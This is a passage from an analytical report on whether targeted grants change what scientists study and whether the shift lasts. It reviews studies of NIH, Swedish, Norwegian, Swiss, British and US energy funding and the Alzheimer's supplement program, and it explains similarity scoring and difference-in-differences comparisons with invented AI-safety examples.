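Scientists' opinions of the targeted topics could also bias the estimated price, and this problem is harder to deal with. Targeted calls often fill gaps in NIH's portfolio, and scientists may have left those gaps because they thought the research was dull or unlikely to work. In that case they would stay away even if changing topic cost them nothing, and the estimate would be too high. Myers acknowledges this possibility. But Hegde and Sampat found that the diseases Congress asks NIH to target tend to offer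 good scientific opportunities. If scientists like such topics, the estimate would be too low. According to Myers's lecture slides, NIH did not appear to target "hot" topics, which makes an underestimate less likely but doesn't rule out an overestimate.

Some scientists may also never have considered the offer, perhaps because they didn't need a grant that year. In Myers's data, only about 16,000 of the 140,000 people he treats as potential applicants apply to NIH annually. His calculation accounts for some scientists applying more often than others, but he assumes that they all see every call. Scientists are presumably less likely to hear about calls in fields they don't follow, and if they miss those calls, their inattention will look like reluctance to move.

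NIH might set aside more money for research that costs more, such as trials with human patients. Scientists would then have no reason to find a call with a larger budget more generous, and Myers would underestimate how strongly they respond to money.

The exact sum also depends on the calculation method. When Myers used logarithms, which compare equal percentage changes, similarity had only about 1.6 times the effect of the budget, rather than three to six times. Extrapolating from a small effect to a large change is also risky. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 30% change requires four times the original amount of money by simple multiplication, but about 35 times if the percentages compound. Closeness to the topic mattered more than money in every version, so that conclusion seems fairly secure. The $4 million figure is better treated as evidence that the price is high than as a precise estimate.

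Most of these problems would make the price higher than the true cost of changing topic. This matters less to a funder who only wants to know whether a larger budget will attract distant researchers, because poor odds and doubts about the topic keep people away as effectively as the need for new skills. But a funder deciding how to respond needs to know which problem is keeping researchers away, since more money will do little to attract a scientist who never saw the call.

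### Whether better applicants make up for the cost

In the abstract of the published paper, Myers suggests that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the additional cost. He was less favorable in the 2018 draft, where he wrote that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research appeared "quite similar".

The appendix gives the raw figures for 4,949 targeted applications and 29,488 open ones. Before applying, both groups had published an average of about 17 papers as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate the main contributors in biomedicine. Afterward, the targeted applicants published 10.3 such papers on average and the open applicants 9.0. These averages include people who didn't win, so they describe who applied and not what the grants achieved. (Myers also compared winners with losers over time, which is a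 better test of the grants themselves.)

A difference of about 14% is useful to a funder but modest, and the two groups did different kinds of research. About 60% of the targeted applications involved human subjects, compared with 38% of the open ones. The targeted applicants were also less likely to be new investigators (20% versus 26%), and their earlier papers appeared in journals with slightly lower average citation rates. Paper counts don't measure whether the targeted work was more valuable.

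Myers's counterpoint is also more encouraging for an AI safety funder who wants more papers than for one who wants to redirect researchers, because the productive applicants may already work close to the topic.

### Why moving is expensive

Changing topics can require new equipment, and Myers notes that single pieces of equipment in a biomedical laboratory routinely cost more than $100,000. Other obstacles are harder to see. A scientist's training affects which ideas she notices and how well she can judge them, she may prefer her old subject, and her colleagues influence what she works on. Myers also remarks in the 2019 article that he knows of no grant whose purpose is just to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory. Funders expect results, so a group has to learn the new subject while it is supposed to be producing papers about it.

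A research group's papers on a new topic are likely to do worse than its earlier ones. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues studied nearly 26 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2020 and about 1.8 million US patents. They scored each paper from zero to one by comparing the journals it cited with those the same author had cited in recent work. Zero means the author cited the same journals in the same proportions, and one means none of the journals overlap. They then checked whether the paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

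The further authors moved from their earlier work, the less often they wrote a highly cited paper. Among papers from 2020, 7.4% of those with the smallest moves reached the top 5% by citations, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly every field and at every stage of a career, and the penalty for moving has grown over the past five decades. They also found the pattern in patents, and authors who moved further were less likely to get their preprints into a journal.

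One weakness of this comparison is that scientists may change topic because their old research is going badly, and their next papers might have done poorly wherever they went. Hill and colleagues therefore studied topic changes prompted by outside events. Some researchers were pushed away from their existing work when a paper they had built on was retracted. Others were drawn into COVID-19 research when the pandemic began. The penalty appeared in both cases. COVID-19 papers were generally highly cited, but scientists whose earlier work was further from the topic benefited less.

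The pivot penalty helps explain why Myers's scientists wanted so much money to change topics. A professor who moves to a distant topic risks publishing a series of papers that get little notice, which will hurt her when she applies for her next grant and her students when they look for jobs. Still, the largest moves in Hill and colleagues' data are extreme, and many applicants to a targeted call would make smaller ones. Citations also measure attention from other scientists, so a funder might be happy to pay for a rarely cited paper if it answers a question that the funder cares about and nobody else is studying.

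A scientist may also have little to gain from starting on a topic early. Myers's slides present a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which a researcher divides her time between a technology people will pay for today and an alternative they may want later. If demand shifts to the alternative, someone else may already have improved on her work and taken the reward. She therefore spends less time on the alternative than would be best for society, and the gap widens as competition increases. A grant could partly offset this by paying for the work before anyone else wants it. Acemoglu's argument is theoretical, and in a published comment on it, Samuel Kortum asks how this discouragement compares with the benefit of having more scientists to learn from.

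### The reasons scientists give

Despite these costs, scientists change direction fairly often, and money is only one of the reasons they mention. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn summarizes her 2025 study of 21 biomedical researchers in several countries, which asked about changes between winning a grant and publishing the results. These changes usually differ from a decision to answer a targeted call, because the scientist already has funding.

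Almost all the researchers mentioned serendipity, such as an unexpected result or a chance meeting, and several said that useful discoveries came from failed work. Collaboration was another common influence. One researcher described it as "where a lot of the magic happens", since a colleague can supply expertise, data or materials that would take a group years to build alone. Working with such a colleague is easier than learning a new subject from scratch, which may be one reason why a researcher's price for moving varies with the people she knows.

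Several interviewees described how institutions made malaria researchers switch to COVID-19 at short notice, which grant-makers have no power to do. Practical obstacles kept some other researchers on their existing topics. Those studying diseases common in poor countries could have trouble getting the reagents they needed to try something else.

Many of the researchers who had changed direction said that their grants had given them a "protected space" to do so. They also cared about the funder's attitude to changes of plan. One compared some funders to trains, which can reach only the scheduled destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Coburn adds that researchers without stable jobs may put their own security ahead of a promising new subject.

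Twenty-one interviews can't show how common each reason is, and scientists may prefer to remember following a lucky discovery rather than money. Still, Coburn's results are compatible with Myers's. A scientist who follows a surprising result into a new area has already learned something about it, so the move is easier for her than for an outsider who has only read the call for proposals. Coburn concludes that funders who want to change the direction of research will probably have to do more than fund work on a particular problem. She recommends flexible grants, support for collaboration and more tolerance of failure, and proposes an experiment comparing ordinary grants with ones that encourage researchers to "follow the story".

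## Whether winning a targeted grant changes what researchers publish

Myers's estimates describe who applies to a targeted call, but a funder also needs to know what the winners do with the money. Grant terms leave a group leader considerable freedom, and she may have already planned some of the work. Several teams have tried to measure the effect of winning by comparing researchers' papers before and after a grant. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the teams compared winners with different groups.

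Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, distinguish two ways a call for proposals might change what someone studies. The application effect is the change that comes from preparing a proposal, whether or not it wins. The funding effect is the further change that comes from receiving the grant. All applicants have read about the topic, thought up a project and perhaps found collaborators, but only winners have promised the funder certain work and have the money to do it.

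### Scoring how close a paper is to a call

To see whether researchers move toward a topic, an evaluator needs a number for how close each paper is to the call. Mancuso and Broström started with the titles and abstracts of all the papers by the researchers in their study. They removed numbers, punctuation and common words such as "the", and reduced the remaining words to their stems, so that "attack" and "attacking" counted as the same word. They then weighted the words on the same principle as Myers's similarity score. A common formula for this, known as TF-IDF, is

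weight = (number of times the word appears in the document) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million papers, a word found in only 100 of them gets about 13 times as much weight per mention as a word found in half of them.

Two papers on the same subject can share few words if, for example, one uses "jailbreaks" and the other uses "adversarial prompts". Mancuso and Broström therefore used latent semantic analysis, which finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. They treated 200 of these groups as topics and described each paper and each call with a list of 200 numbers, one per topic.

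The usual way to compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, is to calculate their cosine:

similarity = Σ a(j) × b(j) / (√Σ a(j)² × √Σ b(j)²)

The numerator is the same kind of sum that Myers used. Dividing by the denominator keeps a long document from scoring higher just because it contains more words. Two documents with the same mix of topics score 1, and two with no topic in common score 0.

Suppose the only topics are attacks, language models and images. A call for research on attacks against language models has weights of 3, 4 and 0. An old paper from the robustness group, about attacks on image classifiers, has weights of 3, 0 and 4, so its similarity to the call is 9/25, or 0.36. A new paper about attacks on language models, with weights of 4, 3 and 0, scores 0.96. But if the group rewrites the abstract of its image paper to mention language models, the weights might become 3, 1 and 4, and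 the score would rise to 0.51 with no change in the research.

Relabeling can therefore raise topic similarity, though in this example by much less than a real change of subject. It can also make researchers appear to have left a topic they still study, if an evaluator looks only for certain words. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examines economists' working papers after the US government restricted certain words in federal grant documents and agency communications. Economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money used the listed environmental terms less often but seem to have kept studying the environment, although the estimates are imprecise.

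Classifying papers by what they cite can reduce both errors. A group can easily add a paragraph about AI risk to an old project on image classifiers, but most of the paper's references will still be to work on image classifiers.

Mancuso and Broström averaged the similarity scores of each researcher's papers for every year from five years before a call to five years after it, then smoothed the averages over three years. They expressed the results in standard deviations because raw similarity has no natural unit.

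### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

As with the paper counts in the invented case, an evaluator has to compare the winners' movement with that of similar researchers. In a difference-in-differences comparison, she subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among the winners:

effect = (winners after − winners before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

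The answer depends on who is in the comparison group, as these invented scores show.

| Group | Before | After | Change | Winners' change minus this group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of the targeted call | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 | |
| Rejected applicants | 0.75 | 0.93 | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Similar researchers who did not apply | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 | 0.12 |
| Winners of open grants | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.05 |

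The winners moved by 0.20 in every case, but the estimated effect ranges from 0.02 to 0.12 depending on the comparison group. Comparing winners with people who did not apply gives the largest estimate because it includes the effects of applying and of being funded, as well as any selection effects. Comparing them with rejected applicants comes closest to isolating the effect of funding, since both groups wrote proposals. Comparing them with winners of open grants instead measures whether it matters that the funder chose the topic, since both groups received money.

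The winners in this example started closer to the topic than the other groups, but the subtraction removes any constant difference between groups. The method fails if the winners were already moving toward the topic faster than the comparison group and would have continued to do so without the grant. Evaluators can check whether the two groups moved toward the topic at the same rate in the years before the call. They can also use matching, choosing a comparison group whose members had similar careers and topics beforehand. Neither precaution detects plans that have not yet led to a paper.

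### Twenty-one Swedish calls

Mancuso and Broström applied this method to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent foundation that spends about $63 million a year on science, engineering and medicine. It issues two or three targeted calls a year on topics it considers important for Sweden's competitiveness. Several of the calls in the study covered computing topics, including software-intensive systems, big data and cybersecurity.

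Between 2011 and 2018 the foundation held 21 of these competitions and received 1,234 applications from 931 people. It sent about half of the applications to outside reviewers and funded 152, or 12% of the total. Unusually, it gave Mancuso and Broström details of all the applications, including the unsuccessful ones. They used a publication database to find everyone in Sweden who had recently published in the relevant fields and could have applied, typically about 6,000 people per call. They matched applicants with non-applicants who had similar seniority, publication records and other characteristics, and whose papers had been about equally close to the call in each of the previous five years.

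| Comparison | Extra movement toward the call (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All applicants and similar non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants and similar non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners and rejected applicants | −0.016 |

In the 2023 working paper, applicants' research moved toward the call by about 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants' research did. Winners moved slightly less than rejected applicants, but chance could easily account for the difference. Mancuso and Broström (2026) report the same pattern in the journal version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, and say they don't claim to have definitively separated the effect of the grants from selection.

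A move of 0.12 standard deviations is small. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would take a researcher from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. The correlations in the working paper imply that, over the whole period, applicants' papers were roughly 0.9 standard deviations closer to the calls than those of other potential applicants. Most of that gap must have existed before the calls appeared, because applicants moved much less than that afterward. In Sweden, as in Myers's data, most applicants already worked on topics close to the calls.

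The finding that winners moved no further than rejected applicants has a standard error of 0.03, so it is compatible with winners moving anywhere from about 0.07 standard deviations less to 0.04 more. The money may therefore have had a small effect on research direction, but probably less than half as large as the movement among rejected applicants.

A grant can also increase work on the funder's topic without changing a group's average similarity. Suppose a group publishes four papers a year on its old subject and two on the topic of the call, and a grant allows it to publish eight and four. The funder gets twice as many papers on its topic, but the average stays the same. Mancuso and Broström looked for this by counting papers. Winners' yearly output rose by 0.9 papers more than that of rejected applicants, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes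 three extra papers a year, so the test could easily have missed a useful increase. They also followed only the lead applicants, so papers published separately by a doctoral student the grant paid for would not count.

There was no sign that the winners were just slow to publish. The gap between applicants and non-applicants stopped growing about three years after the call, and nothing suggested a late rise.

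Mancuso and Broström also tested whether the results varied with a dozen applicant characteristics. Junior men who won seemed to move away from the topic compared with rejected applicants, whereas senior winners and women did not. With only 152 winners and so many comparisons, a few such differences could appear by chance.

Mancuso and Broström suggest two reasons why winning might add so little. First, contracts and progress reports probably do not hold winners closely to the call, which fits the freedom that NSF gives its grant recipients. Second, the foundation may favor projects that are already under way, whose leaders then turn to the "next thing" soon after the money arrives. They acknowledge that their result contrasts with Myers's finding that winners of NIH's targeted grants did move further than losers for a time.

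### Why rejected applicants moved too

Nearly nine in ten of the Swedish applicants were rejected, so most of the movement toward the calls' topics came from people the foundation did not fund. One possible reason is selection. Researchers may have applied because they were already turning toward the topic, and then published the work they had in progress. Mancuso and Broström expect this to be less common in targeted calls than in open ones, where anyone can submit an existing project. That seems too optimistic, since the Copenhagen scientist described choosing from ten projects with preliminary data whenever a call appeared. Matching researchers on five years of publications cannot remove this selection, because publications don't include unfinished projects. Mancuso and Broström acknowledge that the groups may have differed in how much unpublished work they had.

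Publication dates could offer some evidence. A paper that appears a few months after a call probably comes from earlier research, while one that appears three years later could have started with the proposal. But the three-year smoothing makes the two harder to distinguish, because a paper published the year after a call also raises the researcher's score for the year of the call.

Matching can also produce the appearance of movement. Most non-applicants worked far from the calls, and those who resembled the applicants probably included some who were working near the calls only temporarily, for example because they had joined a colleague's project. If they later went back to their usual subjects, the applicants would seem to have moved toward the call even if they had stayed where they were. Using five years of papers makes this less likely than using one, but some of the 0.12 could still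 come from it. The comparison between winners and rejected applicants is less vulnerable to this problem because everyone in it chose to apply.

Mancuso and Broström favor another explanation, the application effect. A researcher who spends weeks on a proposal learns about the topic, develops ideas she may want to pursue even without the grant, and may find new collaborators. They cite a 2019 study by Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin of 775 applicants to a Swiss program for interdisciplinary projects. Whether or not they won, the applicants later published more papers, and in more prominent journals, than comparable researchers who had not applied. They also wrote papers with their co-applicants. However, their papers received fewer citations on average, which fits the pivot penalty.

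If preparing a proposal changes what people study, those who put more work into it should move further. Mancuso and Broström had no direct measure of effort, but reasoned that better proposals, which the foundation sent to outside reviewers, had probably taken more work. Rejected applicants whose proposals went to reviewers moved 0.141 standard deviations further than similar non-applicants, compared with 0.118 for those turned down at the first stage. The difference is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error. Selection could also produce this difference, because the applicants whose proposals went to reviewers may already have been further along with the topic.

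A call might also influence researchers who never apply. Forskningspolitikk's *How project funding contributes to science society communication* describes such calls as a way for society to tell scientists what it needs, so that those already interested in a problem can adjust their work to fit. Some non-applicants in Sweden may have read a call, decided that the topic had a future and taken it up with other funding. The comparison with non-applicants would then underestimate the call's effect.

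The third explanation for the movement of rejected applicants is that they found money elsewhere. Mancuso and Broström cite Jacob and Lefgren's 2011 study of grants and scientific productivity both for the small difference in output between winners and losers and for the idea that losers find other funders. A researcher who fails with one foundation can send much the same proposal to another. Some can also rely on university funding. According to *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), core funding makes up more than 70% of university funding in Switzerland on average, which lets researchers there keep working without project grants.

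If most rejected applicants paid for their projects in some other way, the Swedish study compared researchers funded by this foundation with researchers funded from elsewhere, rather than researchers with and without money for the topic. In that case, money might have been essential to the change of direction even though this particular grant was not. The study does not track the applicants' other grants, so it cannot show how often this happened.

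The three explanations have different implications for a funder. If writing a proposal moves rejected applicants toward the topic, a call can do some good even among people it doesn't fund. If selection explains the move, they would have changed topic without the call. If they moved because they found other money, the result depends on another funder being willing to support the topic, and without one they might return to their old work. An evaluator could check which rejected applicants later won other grants for the same project. If only those applicants moved toward the topic, writing the proposal was probably not enough to cause the change.

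### Targeted and open grants in Norway, Switzerland and Britain

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), an international group that works with research funders, compared targeted grants with open ones. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* (February 2026) summarizes the results for the national research funders of Norway and Switzerland. In both countries, researchers' topics changed gradually, and by similar amounts whether their grants were targeted or open. RoRI found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt shifts.

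Brady, Traag and colleagues presented the method at a conference in 2025, in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. At that stage the project also included the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, and covered more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programs and more than 80,000 from 70 open ones. The team sorted papers into topics using the citations between them. The classification has over 4,000 topics, according to RoRI's *Research funding landscape analysis*. The team then estimated how likely each lead researcher was to publish on a given topic before and after the grant. They used the change among winners of open grants as the baseline, since topics shift even when no funder is trying to steer them.

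Most researchers publish only a few papers on one topic, so these estimates are unreliable on their own. Someone who goes from one paper on a topic to none may not have abandoned it. Brady and colleagues therefore used a statistical adjustment that moderates extreme estimates based on little data. The adjustment is sensible, but it may make it harder to notice a researcher who has written only one or two papers on a new topic.

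The result shows only that targeted grants were not clearly followed by larger changes in what researchers study than open grants were. It is not evidence that grants have no effect, because an open grant can also let a researcher try something new. Changes of the same size can also go in different directions. Suppose 100 winners of a targeted call each shift their work slightly toward batteries, while 100 winners of open grants each shift theirs just as far toward 100 different subjects. The average shift is identical, but only the first group has added noticeably to battery research. RoRI says that its findings do not suggest that targeted funding is ineffective. It also found that funders apply the word "targeted" to programs with very different aims and designs, so some could have worked even if the overall average shows no clear difference.

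A similar comparison in Britain gave a different result. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 people with targeted or open grants in physics, engineering and bioscience. They too identified topics from citations, but they compared each person's papers with that person's earlier work rather than with the text of a call for proposals. Scores ranged from 0, for a complete change in the person's mix of topics, to 1, for no change.

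Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, gives the figures from an earlier version of the study. The median similarity score between papers from before a grant and those that resulted from it was 0.66 for targeted grants and 0.78 for open ones. After matching the two groups on seven characteristics, Madsen and Nielsen found that recipients of targeted grants scored 0.084 lower on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation. When they repeated the calculation in many other ways, the average difference was 0.054. Targeted grants were therefore associated with somewhat larger changes of topic, although most recipients of either kind stayed fairly close to their earlier work.

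The British and the Norwegian-Swiss results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different papers. For the grant period, Madsen and Nielsen counted only the papers that came directly out of the grant, whereas RoRI looked mainly at everything the researchers published. RoRI also found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus than the rest of a researcher's work. Suppose a professor publishes 12 papers during a grant, three from the grant on a completely new topic and nine on her old one. The three papers have a similarity of 0 to her earlier work, but all 12 together have a similarity of 0.95, so her research as a whole has hardly changed even though she has done what the funder paid for.

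A funder that wants a specific question answered should look at the three papers, provided the professor would not have written them anyway, while one that hopes she will specialize in the topic should look at her full list of papers. Neither comparison includes researchers without grants, so neither can show what she would have done without funding.

There may be a similar gap between what researchers propose and what they publish. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with the resulting papers in European Union and NIH programs. The funders' strategies clearly changed the mix of funded projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. Relabeling could explain this pattern, but researchers could also have tried to do what the funder wanted and found it harder than they expected.

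### US energy grants

The evidence most encouraging to funders comes from clean energy. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) studied grants from the US Department of Energy and NSF to see whether scientists change their focus in response to targeted funding, and which calls are best at attracting new people. The Sloan Foundation, which paid for the project, wanted to know who does the research when an agency announces a new priority. Established researchers might switch from other topics, which would speed up work on the priority but take them away from their previous work.

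Popp and colleagues compared the text of papers by funded scientists and matched controls, and found that after receiving a grant, the funded scientists' work became more similar to the grant's topic than the controls' work did. The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which Congress set up to fund high-risk energy research and which explicitly tries to bring new scientists into the field. General calls, such as those from NSF's traditional divisions, shifted scientists' work less. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E is structured differently from most other federal research funders.

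ARPA-E's larger effect could partly reflect who wins its grants. A scientist whose papers already score 0.9 for similarity to a topic can gain at most 0.1, while a newcomer who starts at 0.3 can gain up to 0.7. A program that chooses newcomers, as ARPA-E aims to, will therefore tend to show more movement per person, even if its grants are no better than others at changing what people work on. A funder that copied the wording of ARPA-E's calls but gave the money to specialists could not expect the same result.

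Selection could also explain some of the movement, since matching on earlier papers cannot identify newcomers who had already decided to switch to energy.

### How the comparisons fit together

The studies look less contradictory once their comparison groups are side by side.

| Study | Groups compared | What the comparison tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancuso and Broström | Applicants and similar non-applicants | Whether applicants move toward a call more than others | Yes, by about 0.12 standard deviations |
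| Mancuso and Broström | Winners and rejected applicants | Whether the grant adds to that movement | No sign of it |
| RoRI | Winners of targeted and open grants | Whether targeted grants lead to larger shifts across all of a researcher's papers | No clear evidence |
| Madsen and Nielsen | Winners of targeted and open grants | Whether papers from targeted grants depart further from earlier work | Yes, moderately |
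| Popp and colleagues | Winners and matched controls | Whether winners move toward the topic more than similar scientists | Yes, most of all under ARPA-E |

The US energy result is compatible with the main Swedish one. Popp and colleagues compared winners with matched controls, not specifically with rejected applicants, so their estimate may combine the effects of applying, funding and selection. If Mancuso and Broström had made only that kind of comparison, they would also have found that winners moved toward the topic, and might reasonably have credited the grants. They could tell that the grants added little only because they knew which researchers had applied and been rejected.

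The US energy study and RoRI's are harder to reconcile. Popp and colleagues found that a program seeking newcomers moved researchers further than general calls did, while RoRI found no clear difference between targeted and open grants. The results may differ because RoRI measured how much researchers' topics changed, while Popp and colleagues measured movement toward a particular topic. Another possible reason is that few targeted programs try as deliberately as ARPA-E to recruit outsiders. If most of the Norwegian and Swiss grants went to people already working on the topic, those researchers had little reason to change direction.

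Comparing ARPA-E's winners with its rejected applicants would help show how much the money matters for newcomers. The Swedish calls drew mainly researchers from related fields, who could probably continue with the topic whether they won or lost. A newcomer who loses may be more likely to give up, because she has fewer relevant skills and a weaker record to show another funder. If so, funding would have a larger effect on the researchers who cost the most to attract.

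## What happens after the money ends

A funder that pays a robustness group for three years of work on language models usually hopes that somebody will still be doing that work in year six. This matters in practice because some AI safety programs have already closed. Persistence, meaning how much of a change in direction remains after the grant ends, is harder to measure than the change itself. An evaluator must wait several years, during which both funded and rejected applicants may find other grants and the topic may become more or less popular.

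### Researchers, students and fields

A topic can outlast a grant because the researcher stays with it, because students who trained on the grant take it to their next jobs, or because journals, employers and other funders in the field continue to support it. One of these can happen without the others. Suppose a professor with a safety grant goes back to image classifiers when it ends, but two of her former students start their own groups and keep studying attacks on language models. An evaluator who follows only the professor will conclude that the grant had no lasting effect, although two groups now work on the topic instead of one. The professor may also stay with the topic while all her students take jobs outside safety. And if newcomers can find jobs and funding in a topic, it can survive after every original grant holder has dropped it.

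| What might persist | What an evaluator would follow | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's change of topic | Her papers and grant applications after the grant | She may lack money for a topic she still wants to study |
| The students' training | Their papers and jobs after they leave the group | Students who already cared about the topic may have chosen the group |
| The field's interest | Journals, job openings, other funders' calls and newcomers | The topic might have grown without the grant |

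Group leaders are the easiest to follow, because most of them go on publishing for decades. Students are harder to follow because many leave research altogether, and fields are harder because they have no clear boundary. The best evidence is therefore about group leaders, with little on students or fields.

### Winners and losers of similar quality

To find out how long winners stay with a funder's topic, an evaluator needs to compare them with losers whose proposals were just as good. Myers found such losers because NIH separates scoring from funding. A review panel for a particular area of science scores each proposal, but the money comes from NIH's institutes, most of which deal with a disease or group of diseases. When two proposals with the same score go to different institutes, one may be funded and the other rejected only because the second institute has run out of money. Targeted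 calls have their own panels, so Myers assigned each call to a wider family of panels that cover similar science.

Budgets affected who won. In his sample, 47% of the targeted applications succeeded. A one-standard-deviation increase in "funding distance", his measure of budget luck, lowered the chance of success by 17 to 21 percentage points. His results apply mainly to applicants in the middle of the range, since the best proposals would probably have won whatever the budget.

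Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the objectives of the call. But Myers reports that both differences faded after four to five years, and he suggests that a lasting change in a scientist's focus may require much larger sums. The American Council on Science and Health, a US advocacy group, read an earlier draft of his paper as showing that many researchers returned to their "primary interests" when the award ended. It also quotes Myers as writing that "much larger, sustained levels of investments" would probably be necessary for long-run change. Increasing the size of a grant and sustaining it are different remedies, since a funder could double the amount without making the grant last longer.

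The return to old interests is only one interpretation. According to ACSH, these grants typically lasted four years, so the shift faded at about the time the money ran out. The appendix to Myers's paper follows applicants for five years after the funding decision, which leaves only about a year after a typical grant, and some of that year's papers would have come from work the grant paid for. The study therefore shows that the effect was temporary, but it can't show what the winners were doing ten years later.

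The extra papers and the change of topic faded together. If winners had lost interest in the topic while the grant was still paying them, they should have kept publishing more than the losing applicants, but on other subjects. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, in which the grant paid for an additional line of work, with its own staff and materials, that the group closed when the money stopped. A professor's papers would look the same whether she was glad to leave the topic or wanted to continue but couldn't pay for it.

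Renewals could help distinguish the two. Some of Myers's winners probably renewed their grants and still had funding in the fifth year. If the winners who renewed stayed close to the topic and the others left, money would look like the main reason for staying. But successful projects are more likely both to seek renewal and to get it, so this comparison would have its own selection problem.

The gap between funded and rejected applicants can also close because the rejected applicants shift their work toward the call's topic. These invented figures show how far each group has shifted since applying.

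| Invented case | Winners, year 2 | Losers, year 2 | Winners, year 5 | Losers, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners go back | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Losers catch up | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The gap falls from 0.15 to zero whether the winners leave the topic or the rejected applicants take it up. A funder would be disappointed by the first result and delighted by the second, in which everyone who applied ended up working on its topic. Rejected applicants could catch up by resubmitting under an open call, and those in Sweden did keep pace with the winners. The text of a call also stays fixed while its topic develops. A scientist who wins a grant in 2003 and is still working on the same problem in 2008 may describe it in new terms and cite new methods, which would make her work less similar to the old call even though she never left the topic.

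Myers counted only papers on which the applicant was first or last author. This usually excludes work by former students who take the topic to their own laboratories, so his result doesn't measure how many students stayed with the topic.

If moving to a new topic is as hard as Myers estimates, moving back should be hard too, and researchers who have learned a new subject should tend to stay. Most likely, they don't because few of them had really left their old subject. A group leader with several projects can add one on the funder's topic and keep the rest going, so she loses little of her old expertise and can easily return to it. On this view, specialization explains both why outsiders are hard to attract and why they don't stay long.

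### Alzheimer's supplements

In 2018 the US National Institute on Aging (NIA), part of NIH, began offering extra money to researchers who already held NIH grants on other subjects to add work on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Kramer (2022), who worked in the institute's grants division, wrote that the program had received "a very warm reception" and remained popular.

Under the terms NIH published in 2018, the supplement was supposed to let a project develop a focus on Alzheimer's, but the new work had to stay within the scope of the existing grant. NIH's *Notice of Special Interest* (2022) repeated the offer, and the institutes taking part included those for eyes, the heart, alcohol abuse and infectious diseases. A scientist with a grant to study the retina, for example, might examine whether changes in it are an early sign of dementia. She would keep her equipment, her staff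 and most of her expertise, so switching would be easy. The scope condition would also limit how far she could move from her old subject.

In the version of the supplement for cancer researchers, NIH asked whether the work was likely to "stimulate additional activity" leading to progress on dementia. Reviewers were therefore supposed to consider what might follow from the funded work as well as the work itself.

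Hodes (2024), in *Alzheimer's and Related Dementias Research Update*, counted 203 supplements in fiscal year 2023, costing $70.5 million in total, or about $347,000 each. That would pay for a substantial side project but not a new laboratory. Hodes, then the institute's director, reported what NIH had spent but not how many recipients later won a full Alzheimer's grant or published on dementia after the supplement ended.

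Alzheimer's research as a whole plainly attracted outsiders. According to the National Institute on Aging, about a quarter of the people who received its Alzheimer's awards between 2015 and 2021 were new to the subject. About a third of recipients were new or early-stage investigators. The two groups may overlap, so the newcomers may include young scientists choosing their first topic as well as established researchers who changed direction. Some may also have kept most of their old work.

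Much more money followed. Hodes reports that NIH's funding for dementia research grew sixfold between 2015 and 2023, and *The Alzheimer's Association TrialMatch* puts it at more than $3.8 billion a year, about fifty times what the supplements cost in 2023. NIA also applied easier standards to dementia research. For most of the proposals it reviewed itself in 2022, it accepted scores of up to 40 on Alzheimer's but only up to 15 on other subjects, on a scale where lower is better. It also added small grants, which NIH intended partly for established researchers outside the field who wanted to run pilot studies that built on their expertise.

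A recipient who wanted to continue therefore had better prospects in Alzheimer's research than in much of the rest of the institute's work. The program is a promising example of how to attract people, but a poor test of what happens when money ends, because funding for the field continued. A scientist might have stayed because she had become fascinated by dementia or because dementia grants were easier to win.

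The supplements have become harder to get. In June 2023, NIH replaced the call with one to "help develop" Alzheimer's-focused grants, which suggests that it wanted recipients to go on to full grants (NIH, 2023). By October 2024, money for such supplements was very limited and could not be used to widen a project's scope (Kelley, *NIA Division of Neuroscience Updates*, 2024). Former recipients must now compete for ordinary Alzheimer's grants to continue. An evaluator could follow them and compare them with applicants whose supplements NIH rejected.

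### Biodefense after 2001

After someone mailed anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists in the fall of 2001, the government greatly expanded research on germs that could be used as weapons. By 2003 it was allocating about $1.5 billion a year to this work. The program was large enough to be a good place to look for effects on a whole field, including the topics that researchers might stop studying.

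Many microbiologists thought those effects were harmful. In *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (2005), signed by 758 people, Altman, Bassler and colleagues told the director of NIH that the emphasis on biodefense had drawn money, institutions and researchers away from the rest of microbiology. UCSF (2005), the San Francisco university where several signatories worked, reported the letter's figure of a 41% fall since 2001 in grants to study model microorganisms unrelated to biodefense. (Biologists use model microorganisms to learn how cells work in general.) Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, reported another figure from the protest, a 27% fall between 1998 and 2005 in grants to study disease-causing germs that are not potential weapons.

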